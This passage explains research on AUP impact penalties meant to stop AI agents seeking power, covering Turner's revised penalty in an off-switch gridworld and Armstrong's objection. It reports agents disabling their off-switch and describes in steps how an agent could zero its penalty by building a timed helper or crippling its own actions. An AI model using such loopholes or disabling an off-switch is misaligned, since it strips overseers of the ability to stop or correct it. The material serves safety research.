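Turner tested the formula on the off-switch gridworld level. Under the original penalty, the model-free agent disabled the switch at any λ up to 1. Under the revised penalty, it did so only when λ was 0.125 or less.

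One weakness of the new formula is that it penalises shorter plans less. The penalty for each step along the agent's best route is about λ, however much power the step adds, even if a single action gives the agent complete control. If a key card shortened a takeover from 32 steps to 8, the total penalty would fall to about a quarter, even with perfect estimates. Turner left open whether the formula would lead to suitably mild behaviour in richer environments.

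### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found that an agent can get around both the original and the revised penalty by restricting its own future actions, which keeps its measured power low while its influence grows.

Suppose the robot builds a helper, gives it the key card and then stands still. Doing nothing never incurs a penalty, so the robot's penalty is zero whatever the helper does.

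Building the helper could still incur a penalty, because each step brings the robot closer to completing its task. Armstrong avoids this by making the helper's program depend on when the robot finishes building the helper. If the robot finishes on time, the helper holds the robot back for one turn, then starts the task. If the robot pauses for a turn and finishes late, the helper starts immediately. The task takes equally long either way, so continuing to build adds nothing to the robot's measured power.

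The robot may not need a helper. For example, it could disable its own ability to turn and then walk straight past a button it could no longer press.

Turner largely accepted the objection but doubted that it made the approach unworkable, because he had fixed earlier problems with AUP by changing the design. In his 2022 thesis, he says he does not present an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

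A safety margin can't fix this loophole, because the penalty it multiplies is zero. More frequent recalibration can't either, because the estimates are already correct. A separate evaluator might catch it by counting the helper's power as well as the robot's. The loophole also makes jumps more dangerous, because a clumsy robot can't build a helper like this, so a penalty could pass every test before a jump and drop to zero after it.

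### What researchers have tested

None of the experiments described here tested a penalty on an agent whose ability jumped. These are the closest tests of each design:

| Design | Closest test | What changed during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering λ slowly | Gridworld agents trained with different values of λ | Nothing after training |
| Self-adjusting λ | Gridworld with seasons | The amount of wildlife |
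| Safety margin | Gridworld agents with λ above 1 | Nothing after training |
| High estimate of power | None found | Not applicable |
| Frozen policy | Gridworld agents scored after training | Nothing after training |
| Separate model | Text adventure with weaker overseers | The story, but not the player's ability |
| Turner's revised penalty | Gridworld with an off-switch | Nothing after training |

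As an inexpensive first test, researchers could train an AUP agent on a board with a key that does nothing, then make the key open a door halfway through training. They could count how often the agent picks up the key before the penalty adjusts to the change, and repeat the test with each penalty design.
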